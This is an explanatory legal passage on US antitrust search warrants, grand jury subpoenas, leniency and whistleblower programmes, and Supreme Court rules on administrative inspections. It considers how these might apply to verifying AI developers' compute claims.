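Only the criminal track allows a surprise search. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets judges issue warrants to search for evidence of a crime, and Congress has given antitrust officials no equivalent for civil cases. If FTC staff on a civil case suspected that a company was shredding documents, they could not apply for a warrant themselves. They would have to persuade prosecutors that the shredding was itself a crime.

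### From a tip to probable cause

Suppose three companies, A, B and C, make most of the country's steel drums. A's sales director tells the Division that she has met her counterparts at B and C every quarter since 2024 to agree on prices. After each meeting, B's sales director writes the agreed prices in a notebook he keeps in his office.

According to Chambers, the Division gets tips from other companies in the industry and from other agencies as well as from insiders, and its staff look for signs of collusion in news reports, social media and companies' public statements.

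Secrecy is important at this stage. A 2008 edition of the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Manual* advises staff who don't yet have probable cause to consider developing it before they do anything that would make the investigation public. Even a polite request for information could warn the cartel, but staff can get records from other companies instead. A telephone company doesn't have to tell a customer that prosecutors have subpoenaed the customer's records, and banks will usually agree to keep a subpoena secret for a set period. In the steel-drum case, phone records might show that the three sales directors called each other just before every price increase.

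The Division can also monitor conversations covertly. *Responding to the Initiation of the Investigation*, a chapter for defence lawyers in the Antitrust Grand Jury Investigations Handbook, distinguishes court-ordered surveillance, such as a wiretap, from consensual monitoring, in which a participant in a conversation agrees to record it. For example, A's sales director could record the next meeting. Law firms differ on how common electronic surveillance is. Mondaq's *Rough Seas For International Cartels* (2026) lists wiretaps among the covert methods the Division uses frequently, while the handbook mentions electronic surveillance only in "some investigations".

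The Supreme Court has described probable cause as a "fair probability" that officers will find evidence of a crime in a particular place, so prosecutors must connect the crime to the place. The sales director's story might establish that a cartel exists, but prosecutors need her account of the notebook to justify searching B's offices. They don't have to show that B would destroy the notebook if they asked for it.

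### The application for a warrant

The evidence goes into an affidavit, a written statement sworn to be true by a law enforcement agent, usually from the FBI in these cases. The agent can repeat what other people have said if there is good reason to believe them, so A's sales director doesn't have to appear before the judge. The facts must be recent enough to suggest that the evidence is still there. There is no fixed age limit, but a notebook she last saw six years ago would be a weak basis for a search.

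A senior manager in the Division has to approve the application. The prosecutors then take it to a magistrate judge in the district where the property is. Magistrate judges are federal judges who handle warrants and other preliminary matters. The prosecutors file the affidavit under seal so the company can't read it before the search.

The warrant must name the crime, give the exact location and describe what agents may take. For business records, it is usually enough to describe the kinds that such a business would keep there. A warrant for B's offices might cover notebooks, calendars, price lists and messages since January 2024 that concern steel-drum prices or contacts with A and C. That warrant would not cover B's payroll files or product designs.

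The warrant also sets a deadline for the search. The Division's manual gives a maximum of ten days, but Rule 41 now allows 14. Agents must normally search between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. Searching at night requires a good reason, and the Division rarely asks to do it.

*Dealing with the Antitrust Authorities*, a chapter for companies and their lawyers, treats a surprise search under a warrant as a sign that the government strongly suspects a crime and probably has some evidence. It adds that the Division may already have an informant. A company can infer much less from a CID, since an agency can send one without suspecting the recipient of anything.

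### What happens during the search

FBI agents often arrive early in the morning. They can start searching without waiting for the company's lawyers. The Division's lawyers stay away but answer the agents' questions by phone.

The company has to let the agents in and give them access to the documents, computers and networks that the warrant covers. Its lawyers can watch the search and note what the agents take, but they can't interfere. The company can later ask for copies of seized documents, although Petkoski, Modell and colleagues' *Cartels 2025* (2025) warns that getting them can take a long time.

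Electronic data makes it harder to keep a search narrow. Agents can't read every file on a company's computers during a search to decide which ones the warrant covers. Since 2009, Rule 41 has allowed them to seize or copy whole storage devices and look for the relevant files afterwards. The 14-day deadline applies to the seizure or copying, not to the later review. In the steel-drum case, agents might copy a sales manager's entire laptop to find a few dozen messages, and the government would also hold everything else on it for a time.

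Some of those files will probably contain confidential legal advice. The Division typically sets up a filter team, whose members don't work on the case, to remove privileged documents before the investigators read the rest. The company therefore depends on government staff to recognise privileged material, although it can tell them which lawyers' names to look for.

A warrant must also describe the place to be searched, but a company may not know exactly where its data is stored. According to the handbook, this is a minor problem if the server is close to the place named in the warrant. If a US service provider holds the data, the CLOUD Act lets US law enforcement seek it from the provider even when the server is abroad.

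Employees don't have to answer questions about the suspected crime, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Under EU law, by contrast, inspectors can ask staff to explain facts and documents. The US government also generally can't make someone reveal a password, though a court may allow agents to unlock a phone with the owner's fingerprint or face. An employee who chooses to talk must tell the truth, because lying to the agents can be a crime.

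The company's lawyers may tell employees that they are free to decline an interview, but prosecutors could accuse the lawyers of obstructing justice if they discourage employees from cooperating.

If the agents go beyond what the warrant allows, a defendant can ask the trial judge to exclude the evidence. That remedy comes too late to prevent the intrusion, but unlike in a European Commission inspection, a judge has examined the grounds for the search before it begins.

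### Interviews and grand jury subpoenas

On the day of a search, the Division often sends lawyers and agents to question executives at home or at work. The handbook says these unannounced "knock-and-talk" interviews are very common. Their advantage is that the executives have had little time to compare stories or consult a lawyer.

At the end of the search, the agents should serve a grand jury subpoena for the documents that the warrant covered and anything else the prosecutors need. The subpoena covers copies in other offices and records that the agents missed. Most antitrust subpoenas arrive without a search. According to the handbook, the Division uses subpoenas in virtually every criminal investigation.

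The citizens on a grand jury decide whether there is probable cause to charge someone. The Department of Justice's policy for prosecutors, *Grand Jury*, calls the grand jury an independent body. Gidley and Sokol are more sceptical about the subpoenas issued in its name, which they describe as coming straight from the prosecutor's computer. Prosecutors draft the subpoenas and can send them without a judge's approval.

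Companies seldom succeed in challenging a subpoena. A judge can cancel or narrow one that is unreasonable or oppressive, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991) it has been very hard to argue that the documents are irrelevant. Gidley and Sokol report that many observers regard attorney-client privilege as the only objection left. If a recipient simply refuses to comply, a judge can find it in contempt of court and impose a fine or send someone to jail.

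Lawyers usually negotiate instead. The Division may accept a sample of documents or postpone part of the demand. Its manual tells staff to put every postponement in writing. Otherwise, a company that hid documents could later claim that the staff had agreed to do without them.

The Division's standard subpoena covers all relevant information on a company's computer systems. It details which data the company must preserve and requires it to hand over electronic data in electronic form. Prosecutors can also make the person who collected the documents testify about how they searched for them. This helps check whether the response is complete, and it could work equally well with the engineer who exported an AI developer's training logs.

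A grand jury can also compel testimony and physical samples. If B's sales director denied that the notebook was his, prosecutors could demand a sample of his handwriting. He could refuse to testify by invoking the Fifth Amendment, but prosecutors could compel him to answer by giving him immunity, as with CID testimony. They would probably do so only if his evidence helped them convict someone more senior.

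If staff believe that a company has deliberately withheld documents, the manual advises them to consider a search warrant instead of giving the company a second chance. A judge can approve the warrant on the ground that withholding the documents was obstruction of justice. In principle, the same could happen in a civil investigation, because obstructing a CID is also a crime. So an AI developer that falsified its logs to mislead the FTC could face a search by prosecutors, even if its compute claim was not criminal.

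### Warrants and subpoenas compared

| | Search warrant | Grand jury subpoena |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A magistrate judge approves it beforehand | Prosecutors issue it without a judge's approval |
| Grounds | Probable cause that evidence of a crime is in a particular place | Possible relevance to the grand jury's investigation |
| Who looks for the evidence | FBI agents | The company |
| Warning | None | The company often has months to comply |
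| Chance to object first | No | Yes, but objections rarely succeed |
| Privileged material | A filter team removes it after the seizure | The company's lawyers withhold it |
| Testimony | Agents can ask questions, but nobody has to answer | Witnesses must testify unless they have a privilege |
| Reach | The place named in the warrant | The company's records, but generally not those kept abroad |

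A search warrant is also much faster than a contested civil investigative demand (CID). FBI agents can copy a company's computers within a day of arriving. By contrast, the Division asked a court in November 1994 to enforce CIDs against the media company Time Warner, and the court didn't rule until January 1997.

But the warrant lets agents search only one place at one time. If B's sales director had taken his notebook home the night before the search, agents would need another warrant to search his house. The subpoena would still require B to produce its records wherever they were in the United States, so the two tools work best together.

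### Grand jury secrecy

Prosecutors generally may not disclose what a grand jury has learned. According to Chambers, material they obtain solely through a grand jury subpoena is also exempt from public records requests. These rules protect people the grand jury investigates but doesn't charge, and give companies some assurance that competitors won't see their confidential information.

Secrecy also limits cooperation with civil regulators. Prosecutors can share grand jury material with other officials who need it for a criminal investigation, but they generally need a court order to give it to lawyers working on a civil case. Using civil evidence in a criminal case is much easier, since the Division can present the answers to a CID to a grand jury.

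An agency like the FTC could therefore have trouble learning what prosecutors had found. If a grand jury had subpoenaed a developer's training logs in a fraud investigation, the FTC could not just ask prosecutors for their copies and would have to send the developer its own CID. Documents that agents seized under a warrant may be easier to share because they didn't come from a grand jury subpoena, but a judge may have sealed the affidavit that explains why they matter.

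### Leniency and the race to report

The Division gives cartel insiders a reason to come forward. Under its leniency policy, the first company to report a cartel can avoid prosecution altogether. The policy took its modern form in 1993, when the Division began to offer leniency even after an investigation had started. In 1994, it added a policy for individuals who report on their own.

To qualify, a company must admit wrongdoing and cooperate fully and truthfully. It can't have led the cartel or forced others to join. Its employees can also avoid prosecution if they meet the requirements.

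A company that has just discovered a possible cartel may not know enough to make a full report. It can ask the Division for a marker, which holds its place in line for a limited time while its lawyers investigate. Once the company provides enough information to show that it qualifies, the Division sends it a conditional leniency letter.

Only one company per cartel can win leniency, and the Division's manual describes dramatic differences in outcome between companies that applied at nearly the same time. The policy applies even to cartels with only two members. Each member then has to worry that the other will report first, which makes it harder for them to trust each other.

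A search can start the race for leniency. If agents searched B's offices, A and C would probably hear about it within hours, and their lawyers would have to decide quickly whether to call the Division. The handbook warns that a search may mean leniency is no longer available because an informant has already claimed it. But if the informant is an individual, as in the steel-drum case, the companies might still have a chance. A and C can't tell who the informant is, so they have good reason to call anyway.

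Customers can still sue a company that has leniency. Ordinarily, they can recover three times their losses, and each cartel member is liable for the whole amount. Under a law that Congress passed in 2004 and made permanent in 2020, a company with leniency owes only the actual losses from its own sales if it gives the customers satisfactory help with their case.

This can save a company a lot of money. Suppose that A, B and C each overcharged their customers by $20 million. The total loss is $60 million, which triples to $180 million in damages, and the customers could in principle collect all of it from B. If A has leniency and helps the customers, it owes only $20 million, apart from legal costs.

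### Paying whistleblowers

Leniency does little for an employee who knows about a cartel but took no part in it. She has no crime to confess and may lose her job if she reports her employer. In July 2025 the Division began offering rewards to such people. They can receive 15% to 30% of the amount collected if their original information leads to a successful prosecution and at least $1 million in fines.

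The Division announced its first award, of $1 million, about six months later. *Conspiracy Theories Newsletter, 2026 Edition* (2026), from Axinn, a law firm that defends companies, reports that the case involved rigged auctions for used cars. If the award followed the usual percentages, the government had collected roughly $3.3 million to $6.7 million.

The Division runs the programme with the US Postal Service on an unusual legal basis, which requires the reported crime to affect the Postal Service in some way. In the used-car case, mailing the cars' titles was enough. The Postal Service receives part of the fines, so it has a financial reason to interpret this requirement broadly.

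Employees don't have to tell their company before they go to the Division. A company that discovers a cartel therefore has to race its own staff, as well as its competitors, to report it. Axinn expects companies to investigate complaints faster and report sooner as a result.

Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Division, said it was becoming "a rarity" for an antitrust investigation not to involve a whistleblower. Chambers also describes a surge in tips, many of them credible. These are early impressions from an official promoting his programme and law firms that sell compliance advice. The surge would be more impressive if it led to more convictions, but most cartel investigations take years.

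### Does leniency uncover cartels?

The Division has said leniency is effective at revealing cartels it didn't know about, and Chambers says it has historically been the Division's most powerful way of detecting cartels. Both claims are hard to check because the Division doesn't publish figures on leniency applications or on where its cases come from. Chambers also cites anecdotal reports that the Division now starts a significant share of its cases itself, which suggests that leniency may matter less than it once did.

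Even complete figures would be hard to interpret because nobody knows how many cartels remain hidden. If a leniency policy works, the number of discovered cartels should rise at first as members confess, then fall as companies become afraid to form new ones. A drop in applications could therefore mean that the policy is deterring cartels, or that companies no longer find it attractive.

One objection to leniency is that a company could profit from a cartel for ten years, report it when it is about to collapse anyway, and leave its competitors to pay the fines. The rule against leniency for leaders helps only a little, because a cartel's members may all have played similar roles. The Division's best answer is that without the first confession it might never have caught any of them.

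A confession can also be wrong or exaggerated. A company seeking leniency has to admit a crime, which may tempt it to describe ambiguous contacts with competitors as an agreement. Gidley and Sokol object more broadly that many defendants in criminal antitrust cases plead guilty before seeing the government's evidence, so no court ever tests it properly.

Their main example is the investigation of currency trading at large banks. The organisations involved paid about $10 billion in fines and penalties, but in 2018 a jury took only four hours to acquit the traders at the centre of the case. This shows that a large settlement is weak evidence of what a jury would decide. The acquittal doesn't prove that the banks were innocent, because the traders' trial was separate and prosecutors had to meet a higher standard of proof than civil regulators do.

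A warrant lets prosecutors check an insider's story against documents that nobody has had time to edit. In the steel-drum case, they could compare the sales director's account with the notebook.

### The search of Cortland

On 22 May 2024 FBI agents searched the Atlanta headquarters of Cortland, which managed about 80,000 rental homes in 13 states. The Division was investigating whether landlords had conspired to raise rents, according to Vasant's *FBI raids Cortland Management in Atlanta* (2024). The case centred on RealPage, whose software some large landlords used in setting rents.

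Cortland said the warrant was "limited" and that neither the company nor its employees were targets of the investigation (Inman's *FBI raids Atlanta office of apartment operator Cortland* (2024)). If that was right, the Division had used a warrant to collect evidence about others. This is legal because a judge has to find that the place to be searched holds evidence of a crime, not that its owner committed the crime.

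The Justice Department filed a civil lawsuit against RealPage that August, while the criminal investigation was still open. In December, less than seven months after the search, RealPage announced that the Department had closed the criminal investigation, as Bloomberg Law's *RealPage Says DOJ Closes Criminal Probe Into Rental Unit Pricing* (2024) reported.

Cortland settled the civil case soon afterwards. The Department of Justice's public list of documents in the lawsuit, *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. RealPage, Inc*, includes a proposed judgment against Cortland dated 7 January 2025. That day a Cortland spokeswoman confirmed to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the company's employees were no longer under investigation. The company attributed this to its investment in its own software, which doesn't use private data from outside the company.

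It isn't clear why the prosecutors stopped. They may have found no evidence that the landlords had agreed on rents rather than just used the same software. The Division doesn't prosecute information sharing as a crime in itself, so without an agreement the case would have been a civil one. A judge's finding of probable cause requires much less evidence than a conviction.

### The chip companies and the shipping containers

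On 13 January 2026, agents searched the premises of two chip companies in Silicon Valley. Vasant's *US DOJ targets Chinese-owned Montage Technology in price-fixing probe* (2026) identified one as Montage, a chip designer based in Shanghai. MLex reported that the other was the American subsidiary of Renesas, a Japanese chipmaker, and that agents had also carried out warrants on some of its employees. The Division suspected price fixing in semiconductor components.

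The agents searched both companies at once, which kept either from warning the other. Postal Service investigators took part alongside the FBI, which might suggest that a paid whistleblower was involved. That is only a guess, because they also work on other cartel cases. For example, Assefi thanked them in *Acting Assistant Attorney General Omeed A. Assefi Delivers Remarks on the Indictment*, his speech about a case against shipping container makers.

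A grand jury charged the defendants in the container case in 2025, but the indictment stayed under seal until one of them, marketing director Vick Nam Hing Ma, was in custody in France in April 2026. The Department announced the charges against four manufacturers and seven executives on 19 May, while it was still seeking Ma's extradition (CBS News' *U.S. accuses Chinese execs, shipping container companies of price fixing during pandemic* (2026)). If the Department had announced the charges earlier, Ma might not have travelled to a country willing to arrest him.

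A US search warrant would have been of little use against factories in China, and a grand jury subpoena generally can't reach records abroad either. Prosecutors can ask a foreign government for help under a treaty, but this is slow and may alert the suspects. According to Mondaq, the Division appears to have investigated the container makers covertly, although the Department has not described its methods in detail.

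The manufacturers allegedly limited production to drive up prices, which roughly doubled between 2019 and 2021. They also allegedly deleted documents to hide the scheme. According to the indictment, they didn't trust each other to keep to the agreed limits, so they installed 87 video cameras covering all 49 production lines and set up funds to pay for penalties.

### How often the Division searches

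Searches are a small part of the Division's work, but it is hard to say how small. Petkoski and colleagues say only that the Division "sometimes" carries them out at the start of an investigation, usually with the FBI's help. According to the handbook, virtually every case involves subpoenas, and some also involve warrants.

The Division had 167 grand jury investigations open in 2024, up from 72 in 2015, and it started about 100 new criminal investigations in 2025. Axinn reports that the Division filed 24% more criminal cases in 2025 than in 2024. These figures don't show how many investigations included a search, and a single investigation can involve several searches, as the chip case did.

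## Inspections of business premises under other US laws

The FBI agents who searched the two chip companies in January 2026 needed a judge to find that evidence of a crime was probably inside, but a federal workplace-safety inspector can get a warrant to enter a factory without any sign that its owner has broken the law. The FTC and the Antitrust Division can't get that kind of inspection warrant in a civil case, because no antitrust statute lets them inspect premises. The Constitution limits such inspections but doesn't forbid them. Since 1967 the Supreme Court has set out how officials can inspect a business against its owner's will, usually with a judge's approval beforehand.

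### Camara, See and the administrative warrant

In November 1963 a San Francisco housing inspector made a routine annual visit to an apartment building. The manager told him that a tenant named Camara was living on the ground floor, which the inspector thought the building's permit did not allow. Camara refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and after their third visit the city charged him with a crime for refusing. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that he had a right to insist on a warrant.

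On the same day, the Supreme Court's *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) gave businesses the same protection. A warehouse owner had received a suspended $100 fine for refusing to let a fire inspector into his locked warehouse during a citywide canvass. The justices noted that a company can ask a court to review a subpoena before it faces a penalty for refusing to comply. They saw no reason to give the company less protection when an official wanted to enter.

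A footnote in the same opinion cites two laws that Congress had passed to help officials investigate businesses. The Antitrust Civil Process Act of 1962 created the Justice Department's CIDs, and a 1953 law dealt with inspecting food and drug factories. Congress had therefore already shown that it could authorise inspections, but for antitrust it had chosen written demands.

Camara had also argued that a judge should issue a warrant only if the inspector had reason to believe that his particular home broke the housing code. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because cities could enforce their codes effectively only by inspecting every building from time to time. Faulty wiring, for example, is invisible from the street, and the occupant may not know about it. The Court held that a judge could approve an inspection if it met reasonable standards, based for instance on the time since the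 last visit, the type of building or the condition of the area. A warrant issued on this basis is called an administrative warrant.

Justice Tom Clark, dissenting in both cases, thought such a warrant protected nobody, because a judge who only had to confirm that a building was on the city's list would approve it automatically. He also worried that occupants would refuse inspections. In Portland, Oregon, which asked residents for permission, 2,540 of the 16,171 households that inspectors found at home in 1966 turned them away. The majority replied that an occupant who is shown a warrant at least knows that the inspection is lawful, that the inspector has authority to carry it out, and how far the inspection may go.

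Outsiders can't see an unreported training run, just as they can't see faulty wiring, and a developer that has miscounted its operations may not know it. But the majority also relied on the fact that housing inspectors were not looking for evidence of crime. The comparison would be weaker for a compute inspector who already suspected a deliberate lie, and a judge might ask for a criminal search warrant.

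### Barlow's and the neutral plan

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 let federal inspectors "enter without delay" any workplace it covered, with no mention of warrants. On 11 September 1975 an inspector asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about the company. Nobody had, and the inspector said the company had turned up in the agency's selection process. Barlow refused him entry, and refused again the following January after a court ordered him to admit the inspector.

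In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled five to three for the business owner. The majority noted that British customs officers' sweeping searches of merchants' premises had helped inspire the Fourth Amendment, so it made little sense to leave businesses unprotected. Without a warrant requirement, an inspector could decide alone whom to search and when.

The agency still did not have to show that Barlow's was unsafe. It could get a warrant by showing that it had chosen the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry in an area and how often the agency wants to visit. The Supreme Court therefore required less evidence of a violation from safety inspectors than EU law requires from the European Commission, which needs indications of a violation but not a judge's approval.

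The agency has to have an actual inspection plan and explain it. In its application to the Idaho court, the government said only that the visit was part of an inspection programme, without describing the programme or explaining why Barlow's fell within it.

The government's main objection was that an owner who could send an inspector away to fetch a warrant would have time to hide a hazard. The majority answered that the inspector could get the warrant without telling the owner and return unannounced, and that the agency could write a regulation allowing this. In 1967 the Supreme Court had expected officials normally to seek a warrant only after a refusal, unless they had a complaint or another good reason for immediate entry. It had also left open whether they could get one before their first visit to a business, noting that surprise may be crucial to some inspections. A law that depends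 on surprise would therefore do well to authorise warrants before the first visit.

Justice John Paul Stevens and two colleagues dissented because they thought a warrant without ordinary probable cause made no sense. They would have allowed routine safety inspections without a warrant. None of the eight justices who took part thought the Constitution prohibited routine safety inspections. The agency still works under the majority's rule. Without the employer's consent, it needs a warrant based either on administrative grounds or on evidence of a violation, according to NOAA's training page *Workplace Inspections*.

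### An inspection plan for data centres

Suppose Congress let an agency inspect large AI data centres. The agency might list every US site with more than 50,000 AI chips, visit each one every two years and pick five more at random each year. If an operator refused entry, the agency's lawyers would show a judge the list, the selection method and the date of the last visit. They would not have to show that anyone had misstated a compute figure.

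The warrant would also specify what the inspectors could examine. It might let them count chips, read electricity meters and copy the scheduling logs for certain months, but not read customers' files or copy a model's trained parameters. These limits would matter more than in a typical safety inspection, because much of the evidence would be in records. In Barlow's case, the Supreme Court said that officials must define a search especially carefully when it involves documents. It rejected the safety agency's claim that its inspectors could review, without a warrant, any record directly related to an inspection.

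A neutral plan would also make it harder for an agency to retaliate in the way alleged in the Media Matters case. An agency that wanted to inspect a developer because its chief executive had criticised the president would have to persuade a judge that the developer was due for inspection under the plan.

The FTC could not simply adopt such a plan. An administrative warrant enforces an inspection power that Congress or another legislature has already granted, and the access clause in the FTC Act covers only documents. After *American Tobacco*, a judge would be unlikely to read that clause as allowing entry to data centres.

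### Businesses that inspectors can enter without a warrant

Officials can sometimes inspect businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant. The idea is that someone who opens a gun shop knows the government supervises the trade and accepts the inspections that come with it. The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to liquor dealers in 1970 and gun dealers in 1972.

In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court added mining to the industries that the government can inspect without a warrant. Stone quarries had no long history of federal inspection, but the Court held that how pervasive and regular the regulation was mattered more than how long it had existed. Otherwise, a dangerous industry could escape warrantless inspections merely because it was new.

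The leading test comes from the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). In November 1982 five police officers visited Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn, where he dismantled cars and sold the parts. New York required him to have a licence and a record of the vehicles he held, and he had neither. The officers copied identification numbers from vehicles and parts, checked them on a police computer and found that some were stolen. Burger argued that they should have had a warrant.

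He lost. Even in a closely regulated industry, however, an inspection without a warrant has to meet three conditions:

1. The government has a substantial interest behind the regulatory scheme.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary to further that scheme.
3. The inspection programme is certain and regular enough to be an adequate substitute for a warrant.

New York met the first condition because car theft had increased and thieves often disposed of cars through junkyards. The justices accepted that warrantless inspections were necessary to combat the theft. They found the third condition met because owners could learn from the statute that inspections would happen regularly, who could carry them out and what they covered. The statute also limited inspections to business hours.

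The Supreme Court also held that an inspection does not become unlawful because officers find evidence of a crime. This would help a compute regulator whose routine visit happened to uncover a false report. State constitutions can be stricter. In *People v. Scott* (1992), New York's highest court rejected the Supreme Court's exception for closely regulated industries, so a state AI regulator might need a warrant where a federal one would not.

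### The Los Angeles hotel registers

Los Angeles required hotels to record their guests' names, addresses, vehicles and payment methods, and to show the records to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. A group of motel operators sued, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled in their favor by five votes to four.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a hotel must have a chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. Police could easily provide that chance by issuing a subpoena, which an officer can fill in without suspecting a violation. If they feared that the hotel would alter its register before the hearing, they could guard the register until then. A regulator might similarly want to secure a developer's logs while the two sides argue about whether it may read them, although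 copying the logs would be easier than guarding them.

Los Angeles had argued that hotels were closely regulated. Sotomayor replied that in 45 years the Court had recognised only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards. She wrote that hotels posed no comparable danger and that most of the rules they had to follow also applied to many other businesses. Even if hotels had qualified, the ordinance would have failed the second and third conditions from Burger's case, because police could get a warrant without warning the hotel, and nothing in the ordinance limited which hotels they could choose or how often they could visit.

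Justice Antonin Scalia thought this exaggerated the intrusion. The police wanted to look at one register, and the ordinance gave them no power to enter the private parts of a motel. Traffickers used motels to hold people captive, and he considered spot checks a reasonable way to make sure that motels kept accurate registers. A developer's compute records serve much the same purpose as those registers, so his argument would appeal to a compute regulator, but the Court rejected it.

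Little wrote in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the ruling appeared to restrict the exception for closely regulated industries. The exception is still not limited to the four industries Sotomayor counted, because she was counting only the Supreme Court's own decisions. Lower federal courts have also applied it to other businesses, including commercial trucking. But a government lawyer who wants to add an industry now has to explain what makes it unusually dangerous or unusually regulated.

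### Is AI computing closely regulated?

Under current law, data centres probably don't count as a closely regulated industry, the kind that can be inspected without a warrant. They have to comply with building, electrical and environmental rules, but so do many other businesses. California's law on frontier AI adds duties for a few developers, and export rules restrict where advanced chips can go. These rules are much less extensive than the licensing and regular inspections that gun dealers and mines face. Many data centres also host ordinary websites and company databases, whose owners don't expect to give up any privacy by renting a server.

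The government could argue that the most capable models are dangerous in themselves, which would make AI development more like gun dealing than hotel-keeping. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could, with some reliability, carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours.

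A developer would reply that the danger comes from how people use the finished model, not from the building where the developer trained it. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly that hotels are not dangerous in themselves, even though criminals can misuse practically any business premises. The comparison is imperfect because a data centre produces the model, while a hotel doesn't produce the crimes committed in its rooms, so judges could reasonably disagree about the developer's argument.

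New legislation could make AI a closely regulated industry. Under *Dewey*, AI's short history would not prevent this if Congress created a pervasive scheme of licences, record-keeping and regular inspections. An inspection law by itself might not be enough. Sotomayor remarked that Los Angeles had wisely not argued that its register ordinance alone made hotels closely regulated.

Even then, the government would have to show that inspecting without a warrant was necessary. This would be difficult because an administrative warrant already allows surprise inspections without suspicion. Los Angeles had about 2,000 hotels to check, and the justices still thought warrants were workable. The country has far fewer data centres large enough to train a frontier model, so an agency could probably apply for a warrant every time an operator refused an inspection. Relying on the exception for compute verification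 would save some paperwork but invite years of litigation.

### Inspections under arms-control treaties

Congress has already passed several laws that let officials check companies' activities or records in ways that resemble compute verification.

| Law | Who may enter | What they must show | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 | International inspectors with US escorts | The owner's consent, or a warrant whose standard depends on the type of inspection | Yes |
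| US Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006 | International nuclear inspectors with US officials | Consent or an administrative warrant, with a narrow exception for urgent visits | Yes |
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce Department agents | Normally consent or a warrant for US premises | Yes, with no expiry date |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Officials acting for the President | That the inspection is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act, and probably a warrant if the owner refuses | Temporary, so Congress has to keep renewing it |

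Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into plastics, medicines and pesticides, so under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit ordinary chemical plants to check what each country has declared. Notice for a routine visit ranges from about one day to five, depending on the chemicals involved. The US government must pass the notice to the plant's owner within about six hours if possible.

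The owner does not need a reason to refuse an inspection. If the inspection is routine, government lawyers can then ask a judge for an administrative warrant and explain how the international body selected the plant. This procedure closely follows the approach in the Barlow's case.

The Convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one country accuses another of a violation at a particular site. If a US owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The accusing country might not want to reveal its intelligence to an American judge, so the United States could be unable to deliver an inspection it had promised. Nobody knows how a court would handle this, because no country requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years.

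Congress also protected business secrets. Unless the Convention requires it, inspectors can't examine a company's financial, pricing, personnel or research data. Samples may not go to laboratories outside the United States, and the public can't use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain confidential business information from the inspections. A similar exclusion for research data would be a problem in an AI law, because a developer could claim that its training logs were research data.

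The nuclear law deals more directly with missing declarations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had been checking only the sites Iraq declared. The agency's members then drew up the Additional Protocol, under which countries report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit more places to look for anything left out of those reports. A compute regulator looking for unreported training runs would face the same kind of problem.

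The US version of the Protocol took effect in January 2009. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but they can ask for access within two hours if they are already visiting the site. For these short-notice visits, the implementing law allows entry without consent or a warrant as far as the Fourth Amendment permits, which leaves the courts to decide when such entry is legal. The United States may shield commercial secrets during a visit and exclude sites for national security reasons. Because the country openly has nuclear weapons, its inspections serve mainly to encourage other countries to accept inspections, and they have not seriously tested whether this procedure can catch an American company hiding something.

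Neither treaty law would let anyone inspect an AI data centre. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo on how the US government might oversee AI without new legislation, puts the chemical weapons law among the less promising options. For compute verification, that law's procedures are a more useful model than its powers.

### Export-control investigators

The Commerce Department enforces the rules on exporting advanced AI chips. The Export Control Reform Act lets it inspect the records of anyone subject to those rules, issue subpoenas and seize goods it believes are being exported illegally. Its agents can carry guns, make arrests and execute warrants. They can also check a foreign buyer before the department approves an export and visit afterwards to see whether the chips are where they should be, usually with the foreign government's permission.

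These powers could help to establish who owns how many chips. If a US company said it had bought 20,000 chips for its own data centre but had resold half of them abroad, its shipping and customs records might reveal the resale. They would not show what the remaining chips had been used for.

A training run in Texas on chips that never leave the country is not in itself an export, so Commerce would need a connection to the export rules before it could demand the training logs. LawAI points out that the rules count showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. This could allow Commerce to demand some developers' records, but it would be an odd basis for routine checks on compute claims.

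### Section 705 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could get industry to produce what the military needed. Section 705 lets the President collect the information needed to administer the Act by requiring reports, taking sworn testimony and inspecting a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises, or property".

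Of the current laws that might apply to AI developers, section 705 comes closest to a general power of inspection. Like the workplace-safety law in Barlow's case, it doesn't mention a warrant. A developer that refused entry could make the same constitutional argument Barlow did, so officials would be wise to get a warrant. Willfully failing to comply with section 705 is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, a $10,000 fine or both.

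In practice the government has used the section mostly for questionnaires. According to LawAI, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security surveys industries that matter for defence to find out what they can produce and where their supply chains are weak. The bureau last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. Each survey describes an industry at one point in time, and LawAI found no past use of the section for permanent monitoring.

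The power is also temporary, so a verification programme that had to run for decades would need a more durable legal basis. In 2019 Congress renewed the Act until September 2025. Ball and Frazier still discussed its powers as current law in May 2026, which suggests that Congress had extended them again. Under section 705, the President keeps the power for two years after the Act ends, so a lapse might not remove it immediately.

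### The 2024 reporting proposal

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the most powerful models about their training, the security of their trained parameters and the results of their safety tests. Commerce said on social media that it had started requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but LawAI noted that the department had published no rule explaining what companies had to do.

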